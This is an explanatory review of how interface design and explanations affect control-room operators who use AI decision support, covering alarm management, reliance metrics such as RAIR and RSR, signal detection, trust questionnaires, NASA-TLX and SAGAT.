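# How interface design and explanations affect operators who use AI decision support

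## Operators, decision support and the outcomes that matter

An operator monitors a technical system and decides what to do about it. Operators run chemical plants, power grids, railways and air traffic from control rooms. The information they receive increasingly comes from decision-support systems, which supply alerts, diagnoses or recommended actions but leave the decision to the operator. The operator remains responsible for what happens, whether or not they follow the advice.

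Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have long asked how screen layout affects operators' decisions. AI raises two more questions. The first is whether accompanying advice with an explanation of why the system gave it helps operators tell good advice from bad. The second is whether advice should appear on a dashboard, a screen that keeps charts, tables and controls in view, or come from a language assistant, which answers questions or gives guidance in ordinary language.

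### Work in a control room

Most of a modern plant runs automatically. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and controllers compare each reading with a target and move valves to hold it there. Operators watch the result on diagrams of each plant section (known as mimics), trend charts and a list of alarms. This is supervisory control, which *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

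An alarm signals a problem that needs the operator's action, usually because a measurement has crossed a limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. In a process plant, that response is often a written procedure for that alarm. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes power grid engineers who instead try out remedies in a simulation and choose among them largely by experience. So a decision-support system in a plant may mainly have to find the right procedure, while one in a grid control room may have to propose a remedy that the engineer had not considered.

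For much of a shift little happens, and attention drifts. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu simulated a four-hour nuclear shift with 36 people who had no nuclear experience. Participants gave the main display their sole attention only about half the time. When a fault sets off other faults, the alarms arrive together. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives the industry's definition of an alarm flood as alarms coming faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Real floods can be far worse than that example. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes investigators at the oil company Esso who counted 8,500 alarms in one twelve-hour shift, about twelve a minute.

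An electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on the morning of 24 July 1994. Liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, though the control system indicated that the valve was open. About five hours after the upset, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped and exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists screen graphics that gave no overview of the process and an excessive number of alarms among the failures, along with poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down. The interface was one of several causes, but it made it hard for the operators to work out that one vessel was filling.

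### From sensor to action

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In the hardest scenario, the cooling water to a heat exchanger fails and the reactor is at risk of overheating. A field operator has to repair the fault on site, and until the eighteenth minute the control room operator must keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

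Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe an AI support system for this simulator. Its advice, like everything else on the screen, relies on sensor readings. If a thermometer is faulty, the system gives advice for conditions that don't exist in the plant. Similarly, a symbol marked "open" misleads operators if it is the only indication they have and the valve is shut. The interface can help by showing a related measurement beside the doubtful one, such as the flow downstream of a valve next to the valve's indicated position.

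The readings go into an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that engineers build from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant. The diagram estimates how likely each possible fault *h* is, given the readings, and then scores each available action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings)

Here U is a number for how good or bad the result of that action would be under that fault, and the sum runs over the faults. The system recommends the action with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diagram gives an 80% chance of a real cooling failure and a 20% chance of a faulty thermometer. Cutting the methanol feed loses 10 units of production in either case. Waiting loses nothing if the thermometer is at fault and 100 units if the cooling has failed, so its expected loss is 80, and the system recommends cutting the feed. It would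 recommend the same at a 15% chance of cooling failure, because the expected loss from waiting would be 15, which is still more than 10. An operator who sees only "cut the feed" cannot tell whether the cooling probably needs repair or the thermometer is probably faulty.

When the procedure calls for a controller setting, a second model suggests an exact value. This model is a neural network trained by trial and error on the process (deep reinforcement learning), and its reasoning is much harder to inspect. Abbas and colleagues therefore check the value against a range supplied by the influence diagram. The operator sees the value only if it falls within that range. Otherwise, the screen shows the procedure and the range.

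The result appears in a suggestion box beside the alarms and procedures, with the probable root cause, sometimes before any alarm has sounded. When the suggestion changes, an acknowledgement box blinks, which catches the eye in a quiet moment but is only one of many blinking signals during an alarm flood. Designers can also change the form of the advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a power transmission operator. It sets out evidence for and against a range of options, instead of offering one recommendation to accept or reject as other tools do.

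The operator now has to judge whether the suggestion fits the trend chart, the other alarms and what the field operator has just reported by radio. An explanation can speed up this check, or it can take time the operator does not have. Mussi and colleagues use a concept from grid operation, the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the reactor will overheat in twelve minutes and a change of feed needs four minutes to work, the operator has eight minutes to decide, including any time spent reading.

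The last step is the action. In the formaldehyde simulator, an operator who agrees with the advice acknowledges it and then makes the adjustment by hand. Because these steps are separate, clicking the acknowledgement box does not prove that the operator followed the advice, and the operator can still make a slip after clicking it. The plant then responds, the sensors register the response, and the loop begins again.

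Other systems use different models in the middle of this path, such as a machine-learning classifier, which learns patterns from many past cases with known answers and assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of categories. Given the last ten minutes of readings, it might output "cooling failure, 0.83". Its designers never write down the rule that connects the readings to the answer, and if the classifier is a large neural network, nobody can find the rule just by inspecting it.

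A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. It generates its answer one fragment at a time. In a control room, it may use procedures, live readings or a classifier's output, and it can describe an incorrect diagnosis as fluently as a correct one.

### Five outcomes that can come apart

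Performance is how well the operator handles the situation, and it can be measured in several ways. Amazu and colleagues recorded how quickly participants reacted, how close their settings came to the values in the written procedure, and what happened to the plant, from "safe" to "reactor overheated". These measures may not agree. Abbas and colleagues point out that the procedure's value is a fixed average while the AI's suggestion changes with the state of the plant, so an operator who follows the AI perfectly may score lower on accuracy.

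Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. It depends on the person as well as the task, so an alarm list that overwhelms a trainee may leave an experienced operator with capacity to spare.

*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* describes situation awareness as a core requirement for work of this kind. The psychologist Mica Endsley's model divides it into three levels. In the reactor example, the operator first notices that the temperature is climbing, then understands that lost cooling is causing it, and then anticipates roughly when the reactor will overheat. With a suggestion box, an operator can reach the right setting without noticing, understanding or anticipating any of this.

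*Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a paper on supervisory control, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Operators who trust a system too little spend effort checking good advice, and those who trust it too much stop monitoring it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the operator does with the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two because people can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

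Suppose two operators each face ten upsets, and the system's advice is right in nine. The first operator accepts all the advice and handles nine upsets correctly. The second rejects the one wrong suggestion and handles that upset well, but also rejects a correct suggestion and mishandles that upset, so also gets nine right. Their scores are the same, but the first operator over-relied once and never distinguished good advice from bad, while the second caught the system's error and under-relied once. If the system becomes less accurate, the first operator's score will fall with it.

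The other outcomes can mislead in the same way. If the system diagnoses a faulty thermometer when the cooling has in fact failed, an operator who accepts the diagnosis will have little to do and will report a low workload while the reactor keeps heating. If the interface also shows a chart of the sensor readings behind each diagnosis, operators may well rate the system as more trustworthy but still accept the same wrong diagnoses as before.

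Evidence suggests that at least one such split is common. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* distinguishes four stages that automation can take over: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. It cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation was associated with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed and people had to take over. Researchers who measured only workload and routine performance would have seen the benefits and missed the drawbacks.

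Few control room studies measure enough to detect such a split. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 papers from the past decade. Twenty dealt with situation awareness, twelve with trust and seven with explainability, and three of the papers dealt with all three topics.

### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

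Researchers use "explainability", "transparency" and "interpretability" loosely, so the meanings change from one paper to the next. Theis and colleagues found no single established definition of any of the three. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable and relevant information on how an AI application arrives at its results. Definitions of interpretability are often close to that, though Theis and colleagues quote a more demanding one, which requires that users be able to predict the method's output correctly. Mussi and colleagues list transparency, interpretability and explainability as separate properties, while Leyli-abadi and colleagues use "transparency" for assistance that is both interpretable and explainable, even though the two papers came out in the same year and share several authors.

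Interpretability, transparency and explanation are still worth distinguishing. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produced its output. An engineer can trace how a small influence diagram gets from a reading to a recommendation, but cannot do this with a large neural network. Transparency is how much of the system's reasoning, limits and uncertainty the interface shows. An explanation is a particular piece of information about why the system gave specific advice.

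In the reactor example, "cooling failure suspected because flow fell before temperature rose" is an explanation. A warning that the model's training data included no cooling failures during start-up makes the system more transparent without explaining the diagnosis, and it may be more useful. An interpretable model can also have an opaque interface, if the designer shows the recommendation and hides the diagram. An experiment that adds "transparency" may therefore have added a reason, a confidence figure or a warning about limits, and there is little reason to expect these to affect operators in the same way.

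### The central question

Evaluating an interface requires separate comparisons of operators' decisions with those they make using another interface, those they make without the system, and those the system makes alone. A new interface that raises operators from seven correct decisions in ten to eight has helped them, but if the system alone gets nine right, they are still rejecting some of its good advice.

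Researchers call it complementarity when a human-AI team performs better than either the human or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as L(team) being smaller than both L(human) and L(AI), where the loss L measures error on the same set of cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Gains over people alone were larger where the AI gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since studies with explanations may differ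 from the rest in other ways.

These averages apply only loosely to a control room, because they mix decision tasks with creative ones, results vary enormously between studies, and the analysis leaves out the rule-based aids and simple predictive models that plants also use. A strong result for the AI alone also does not settle who should decide. It reflects only the cases in the test, and operators are there partly to handle upsets that nobody thought to test and faults that someone has to repair on site. The AI's solo score is still a useful baseline, because without it researchers cannot tell whether operators using the AI outperformed it or only fell short of it by less than before.

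## Measuring decisions, trust and reliance

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 16 reported accuracy. Scoring it requires cases with known answers, so researchers use simulated faults or past cases whose outcome they know.

Response time is usually the interval between an alert or suggestion appearing and the operator acting on it. A short time is hard to interpret, because an operator who acts after 20 seconds instead of 60 may have found the evidence sooner or may not have looked for it. Comparing times on right and wrong advice helps, because an operator who checks suggestions ought to slow down when one conflicts with the sensor readings. Average times leave out operators who never acted, so a study of urgent work has to count missed deadlines separately.

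Neither score measures how the advice changed the operator's decisions. An operator who handles 14 of 20 alerts correctly with an AI system might have handled the same 14 correctly without it.

### Deciding twice

Most researchers deal with this by asking each participant to decide twice. The participant studies the case and answers, then sees the AI's advice and keeps or changes the answer. The procedure comes from psychological research on how people use each other's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it.

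In an invented example, an operator judges whether each of 20 alerts is a real fault or a false alarm. The AI classifies 14 correctly. Before seeing its advice, the operator is right on 9 of those 14 and on 3 of the other 6. The operator keeps the first decision when the AI agrees with it and sometimes switches when the AI disagrees.

| First decision | AI advice | Alerts | What the operator does | Right at the end |
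|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | Keeps the answer | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Switches on 4 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Stays on 1, switches on 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Here the operator and the AI initially agreed on 12 of 20 alerts, and the operator switched to the AI's answer on 6 more, so the fraction is 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the operator switches to the AI's answer, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Both fractions describe how much influence the AI had, and neither calculation depends on whether its advice was correct.

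Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR (some papers insert "positive" before "AI"), covers the cases with a wrong first decision and right advice. It is the share of them in which the operator switches:

RAIR = 4 / 5 = 0.80

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the cases with a right first decision and wrong advice. It is the share of them in which the operator stays:

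RSR = 1 / 3 = 0.33

This operator readily accepts good advice but is poor at resisting bad advice. Accuracy rises from 12 out of 20 (0.60) to 14 out of 20 (0.70), the same score the AI achieves alone. The final number of correct answers is 9 + 5 × RAIR + 3 × RSR, and it exceeds the AI's 14 only if the operator catches more of the AI's errors than they reject of its correct suggestions. In the example, the operator caught one error and rejected one correct suggestion, so the two cancel out. Catching one more error would have raised the score to 0.75. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when it produces complementarity, so this operator's reliance does not qualify.

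In their own experiment, they applied the measures to data from 199 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference well within chance. Final accuracy was 54% without highlighting and 56% with it, and participants did not do significantly better with advice than alone.

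Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that alone would have lowered RSR. The data are compatible with this but don't establish it. Each RSR figure has a margin of about three points either way, so a real drop of several points could have gone undetected.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features of the case had mattered. But RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have hidden this drop and made examples look like the better choice.

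Splitting results by whether the AI was right can also make an apparent gain less convincing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise the overall rate, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

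Published over-reliance rates need similar care, because researchers calculate them differently and the same behaviour can give different rates. The operator in the example ends up agreeing with wrong advice on 5 of 6 alerts, a rate of 0.83. The operator had judged three of those six alerts correctly at first and switched to the wrong advice on two, so counting only those three gives a rate of 0.67. One formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same two alerts by all eight disagreements, which gives 0.25.

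RAIR and RSR suit advice that is plainly right or wrong. If the system suggests a number, such as a controller setting, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the operator moved towards the suggestion divided by the gap between the operator's first choice and the suggestion. An operator who first chose 40, saw a suggestion of 60 and settled on 55 gave the advice a weight of 0.75.

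### Does the first decision change the second?

The main objection to asking for two decisions is that making the first one changes how people behave. In the formaldehyde simulator, the suggestion box may show a root cause before any alarm has sounded, so an operator may never form a view without it. The two-step procedure forces them to form one, after which they may examine the advice more critically or defend their first answer. In both cases, operators in the experiment would act more independently of the advice than operators on shift.

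The evidence for this is indirect. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing (designs that push people to think before accepting advice) among the few interventions that have improved appropriate reliance. If thinking first makes people better at using advice, an experiment that makes everyone think first may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

A second decision also takes time, which matters if the operator has eight minutes to save a reactor. And RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the operator and the AI agreed from the start, including the three alerts in the example where both were wrong. In a plant, cases where both are wrong could be the most dangerous, because the advice confirms the operator's mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all cases of initial agreement because they can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves when the two answers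 are identical. This can leave very little data, which affects how large a trial has to be. The RSR in the example is based on three alerts, so a single different decision would change it by 0.33.

Unless people make a first decision before seeing an AI's advice, researchers don't know what they would have decided without it. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem because it used a one-step design. The researchers asked 295 people online to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others, and the prediction was right for half the faces. Participants agreed with it on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and on 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. The supposed source made no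 significant difference. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful and disregarding it more often when it was not.

But the gap of 13 faces would appear even if nobody had read the guidance. In an earlier experiment that served as the baseline, people judged such faces without guidance and were right 67% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the predictions would still match about 27 of the 40 right ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. Participants agreed with about four more predictions of each kind, so the guidance seems to have swayed them about equally whether it was right or wrong. This fits with their overall accuracy of 66%, which was no better than the baseline. The calculation is rough because the baseline comes from different people. Pearson and colleagues could have checked it directly if they had recorded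 each participant's decision before showing the guidance.

Researchers can get a baseline without asking for two decisions on every case. They can give a separate group no advice, or have the same people work through one set of cases alone and another with the AI. Both methods show whether advice helped on average, but not which decisions it changed, so they can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. Asking for a first decision is less of a problem in a study that compares two interfaces, because it affects both groups. The difference between the interfaces may carry over to a control room even if the absolute rates don't. This doesn't hold if one interface is meant to guide the operator's thinking from the start, because the two-step procedure hides it until the operator has already reached an answer.

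### Sensitivity and bias in alarm tasks

Accuracy treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, and in a plant they rarely are. Signal detection theory keeps them apart. A hit means acting on a real fault, and a false alarm here means acting when there is no fault. From the rates of each, researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, which is how well the person tells the two situations apart, and bias, written *c*, which is how ready the person is to act at all:

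d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot distinguish faults from normal operation. A negative *c* means the person is inclined to act, and a positive *c* means they are reluctant to.

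Suppose an operator sees 50 real faults and 50 harmless disturbances. With the old display, the operator acts on 40 of the faults and 10 of the disturbances. These rates of 0.80 and 0.20 have z values of 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and *c* is 0. With a new display, the operator acts on 45 faults and 17 disturbances. The rates are now 0.90 and 0.34, with z values of 1.28 and −0.41, so d′ is 1.69 and *c* is about −0.43. Because d′ has barely changed, the operator is no better at telling faults from disturbances. The lower *c* shows that the operator catches more faults by being more willing to act. That may still be worthwhile if a missed fault wrecks a reactor and a false alarm takes up ten minutes of someone's time, but a designer could have achieved the same result by telling operators to act on weaker evidence.

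The same measure lets researchers compare a person, an alarm system and the two together on one scale. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) made this comparison with 80 students in Tel Aviv in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The students looked at pictures of vertical bars that stood for products and decided from each bar's length whether to pass the product or reject it. They completed 60 trials alone, then 200 with a red or green cue from an alarm system. Half the students had a system that was better at the task than they were, and the other half had one that was worse. Only some students in each half learned after every decision whether they had been right.

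| Sensitivity (d′) | With the better system | With the poorer system |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone (average of all 80) | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| System alone | 2.60 | 1.05 |
| Together, no feedback | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Together, with feedback | 2.48 | 1.61 |

Without feedback, students with the better system did not do significantly better than students alone, so they missed most of its potential benefit. With feedback, they gained much of that benefit, though they would still have done slightly better by following every cue. The poorer system worsened students' performance, and they kept using it even with feedback.

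Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes the same shortfall as common in automation research, with people often making the team less accurate than the automation alone. But the bar task differs greatly from control room work. Half of the products were faulty, whereas real faults are rare, and the students who received feedback got it immediately after each decision. An operator may wait hours for a field report, or never learn whether an ignored alarm mattered.

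Alarm researchers also use the word "reliance" more narrowly than most other researchers. To them, compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means doing nothing because the system is silent. The distinction is useful because different faults reduce each one. Patton explains that frequent false alarms make people slower to respond when the system sounds, while missed events make them less willing to depend on its silence. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance as shifts in *c* from each student's value when working alone.

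Values of d′ can be hard to compare across papers because each may define a hit differently. Pearson and colleagues counted a correct answer with correct guidance as a hit and an incorrect answer with incorrect guidance as a false alarm. In a task with two possible answers, both are cases of agreeing with the guidance. Their negative *c* of −0.28 therefore measures a tendency to go along with the guidance, rather than a tendency to call faces real, as they interpret it. The average agreement rates they report, 30.3 and 17.3 out of 40, give almost the same value (−0.26).

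### Asking people about trust

Trust questionnaires differ mainly in what they cover and when people answer them. A propensity scale measures how readily people trust technology in general, before they use the system. One example is the Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire, which has six statements that people rate from 1 to 5. To measure trust in a particular system, many researchers use the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which people fill in after using the system. Its 12 items, rated from 1 to 7, cover both trust and distrust, and researchers either combine them into one score or report the two separately. Schemmer and colleagues used only four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", and Wiczorek and Meyer asked a single question. Trust scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

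Memory and the way a task ended can distort ratings that people give afterwards. An operator who nearly lost the reactor in the final minute may mark down a system that had helped for an hour. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, instead had participants move a trust slider every 30 seconds during a simulated satellite surveillance task. They gave everyone the same definition of trust beforehand and told them to rate their trust in this system on this task only. The slider picks up changes that a final questionnaire would miss, but interrupting an operator twice a minute during a real alarm flood would be hazardous.

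Answers to any trust questionnaire are a weak guide to behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was "quite low" on average. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Designers can therefore expect an upgrade to change what operators do less than it raises their trust scores.

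One of the few tests with professionals found no link between trust and reliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once, any of which they could hand over to automation. Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust also reported more trust in this system, but neither rating predicted how much they used it. The task mattered far more, as they chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and system monitoring in only 24. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship between trust and use, since a simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

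Larger studies do sometimes find a correlation between trust and reliance. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students who trusted the system more after training were somewhat more willing to pass a product on a green cue (a correlation of 0.31), but no more willing to act on a red one. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But within each of the three explanation conditions it lists, the correlation was negative. This can happen when one version of an interface raises both average trust and average agreement. The pooled correlation then reflects differences between the interfaces and is weak evidence of whether a more trusting person follows more advice.

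The same change can also affect trust and use differently. Feedback made Wiczorek and Meyer's students follow the cues more but barely changed their trust ratings. The paper's abstract mentions an increase in trust, but the results section does not support it. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting raised RAIR, while trust stayed at 4.4 out of 7.

Trust reported in a questionnaire can differ from behaviour partly because the questionnaire covers the system as a whole, while each decision concerns one case. A person can trust an adviser in general and still see that a particular suggestion is wrong. Qin and colleagues add that behaviour also reflects workload, strategy and the constraints of the situation, so it is an imperfect measure of trust, just as a questionnaire is an imperfect measure of behaviour.

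Self-confidence may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In Patton's experiments, people who could choose whether to use automation used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer found no relationship between confidence and use, but their cues were always on the screen. Confidence may matter more when a person has to decide to turn the help on.

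People do not report their own reliance very accurately either. At the end of the face experiment, Pearson and colleagues asked participants how much they had used the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of 80 faces, and those who said they had not used it agreed on about 44. Pearson and colleagues suspect that some participants misremembered. The answers may also have been accurate, since the question asked whether people had used the guidance to help them decide, and someone can consult every prediction and still reject a third of them.

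## Measuring workload and situation awareness

Researchers can check what people say about their own reliance against a log of their decisions, but there is no such log for mental workload. They either ask operators how hard the work was or infer workload from signals such as pupil size and heartbeat, which also respond to other things. Situation awareness is easier to check, because an operator who believes that a valve is open is either right or wrong. But finding out what an operator believes usually means interrupting the work.

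### NASA-TLX

Most workload studies use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people usually fill in straight after a task. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. The questionnaire has six subscales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of five:

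- mental demand: how much thinking, searching and deciding the task required
- physical demand: how much physical activity it required
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- performance: how successful they think they were
- effort: how hard they had to work to perform at that level
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

On the performance subscale, 0 means good and 100 means poor, which is easy to get backwards. An operator who thinks they did well and marks 90 instead of 10 raises the average of the six subscales by about 13 points.

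That average is the raw score. Suppose an operator gives ratings of 70, 10, 60, 40, 65 and 55, in the order of the list:

Raw score = (70 + 10 + 60 + 40 + 65 + 55) / 6 = 50

For the weighted score, the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to their workload. The number of times they pick a subscale becomes its weight. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1:

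Weighted score = (5×70 + 0×10 + 4×60 + 2×40 + 3×65 + 1×55) / 15 = 61.3

The raw and weighted scores differ by 11 points for the same answers, so a paper has to state which one it used. Much of this gap comes from the physical demand rating, which is low in most seated jobs and lowers the raw score.

The weights exist because people mean different things by workload. But anyone who makes the pairwise choices consistently gives one subscale a third of the total weight and another none, even if they think all six matter about equally. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that researchers could use either. Many researchers now skip the weighting because it takes participants longer.

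Either score can hide what an interface changed. If a new display cuts this operator's mental demand from 70 to 40, the raw score falls by only 5 points. If it also raises frustration from 55 to 85, the raw score is back at 50, and a researcher who reports only the total will conclude that the display made no difference. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues about this "hidden cost" of a single total. Reporting the subscales as well avoids this problem, but testing all six separately creates six chances of a false positive.

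### The argument over its routine use

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed recent case against using the NASA-TLX questionnaire by default. They searched the proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload. All but two used NASA-TLX. In a random sample of 75 papers, researchers used 22 terms for what NASA-TLX measures, 14 papers altered the scale, and only 16 stated whether they used the raw or the weighted score. Several gave no reason for measuring workload.

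Babaei and colleagues also tested the questionnaire in an online experiment. The 98 participants typed sentences with a single key, pressing it when the tile they wanted lit up. Each tile stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Participants needed 5.6 steps per character in the easy version and 11.8 in the hard one, yet the average raw scores were 52 and 48 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer, 17-item Multiple Resources Questionnaire did not distinguish the versions either.

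This is weaker evidence that NASA-TLX is insensitive than it looks. Steps in the hard version took half as long, so 11.8 of them lasted about 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds in the easy version. The two groups therefore typed at nearly the same speed, and people in the hard version may have let more tiles go by without feeling a heavier workload. Each person also tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues accept that one experiment cannot invalidate a scale. Their result still matters to anyone who finds no difference in NASA-TLX scores, because most CHI experiments have far fewer than 98 participants and would be even more likely to miss a real difference.

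A more basic objection is that arithmetic on the ratings may not be meaningful. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that a rise from 60 to 80 may not represent the same increase in workload as a rise from 40 to 60, and they recommend statistical tests that use only the order of the ratings. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether researchers may add or average the subscales. These doubts are a reason to be wary of small differences between averages and of claims that one interface imposes "a third more" workload than another.

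Hart argues for keeping the questionnaire. She surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it and judged it easy to use and reliably sensitive to the changes that experimenters made. Critics object that some subscales seem redundant because they tend to rise and fall together, a pattern that *Synthetic TLX* (2026) also notes. Hart replies that this is to be expected if they all measure aspects of the same thing. She also values the subscales for diagnosis, since high temporal demand and high frustration call for different design changes.

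Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, used NASA-TLX to compare a dashboard with a language assistant. They chose it because its problems are well documented and because it is the standard in their field, which lets them compare results with earlier work. They used the raw score because weighting asks more of participants and there is little evidence that it adds diagnostic value. NASA-TLX is a reasonable choice for comparing two interfaces, because many of its faults affect both ratings alike if the same people rate both interfaces in balanced order, using the same version of the questionnaire.

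The NASA-TLX works much less well as an absolute measure of workload than as a relative one. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 237 papers in which average scores ranged from 6 to 89, and people who only waited still scored 12 and 15. Ratings also shift with the preceding task. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were a long way from identifying a "redline", a score above which workload is too high, so a score of 61 does not mean that an operator is overloaded.

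### Asking what the operator knows

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests an operator's knowledge directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hides the screens and asks questions with known answers. In the reactor example, the experimenter might ask whether the temperature is rising (noticing), which fault explains it (understanding) and whether it will cross the alarm limit within five minutes (anticipating). The score is the share of correct answers. Researchers should report it separately for each level, because a suggestion box could help operators name the fault while making them worse at anticipating what happens next, and a combined score would hide that difference.

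Published guidance for SAGAT calls for at least two or three freezes per scenario, none in the first three minutes, each lasting no more than two minutes and covering about 10 to 15 questions. Because it requires freezes, the method cannot be used in a live plant. The questions may also prompt operators to watch neglected readings more closely after the restart. And because the screens are blank, SAGAT measures only what operators remember, so an operator who has forgotten a flow rate but knows exactly where to find it gets the question wrong.

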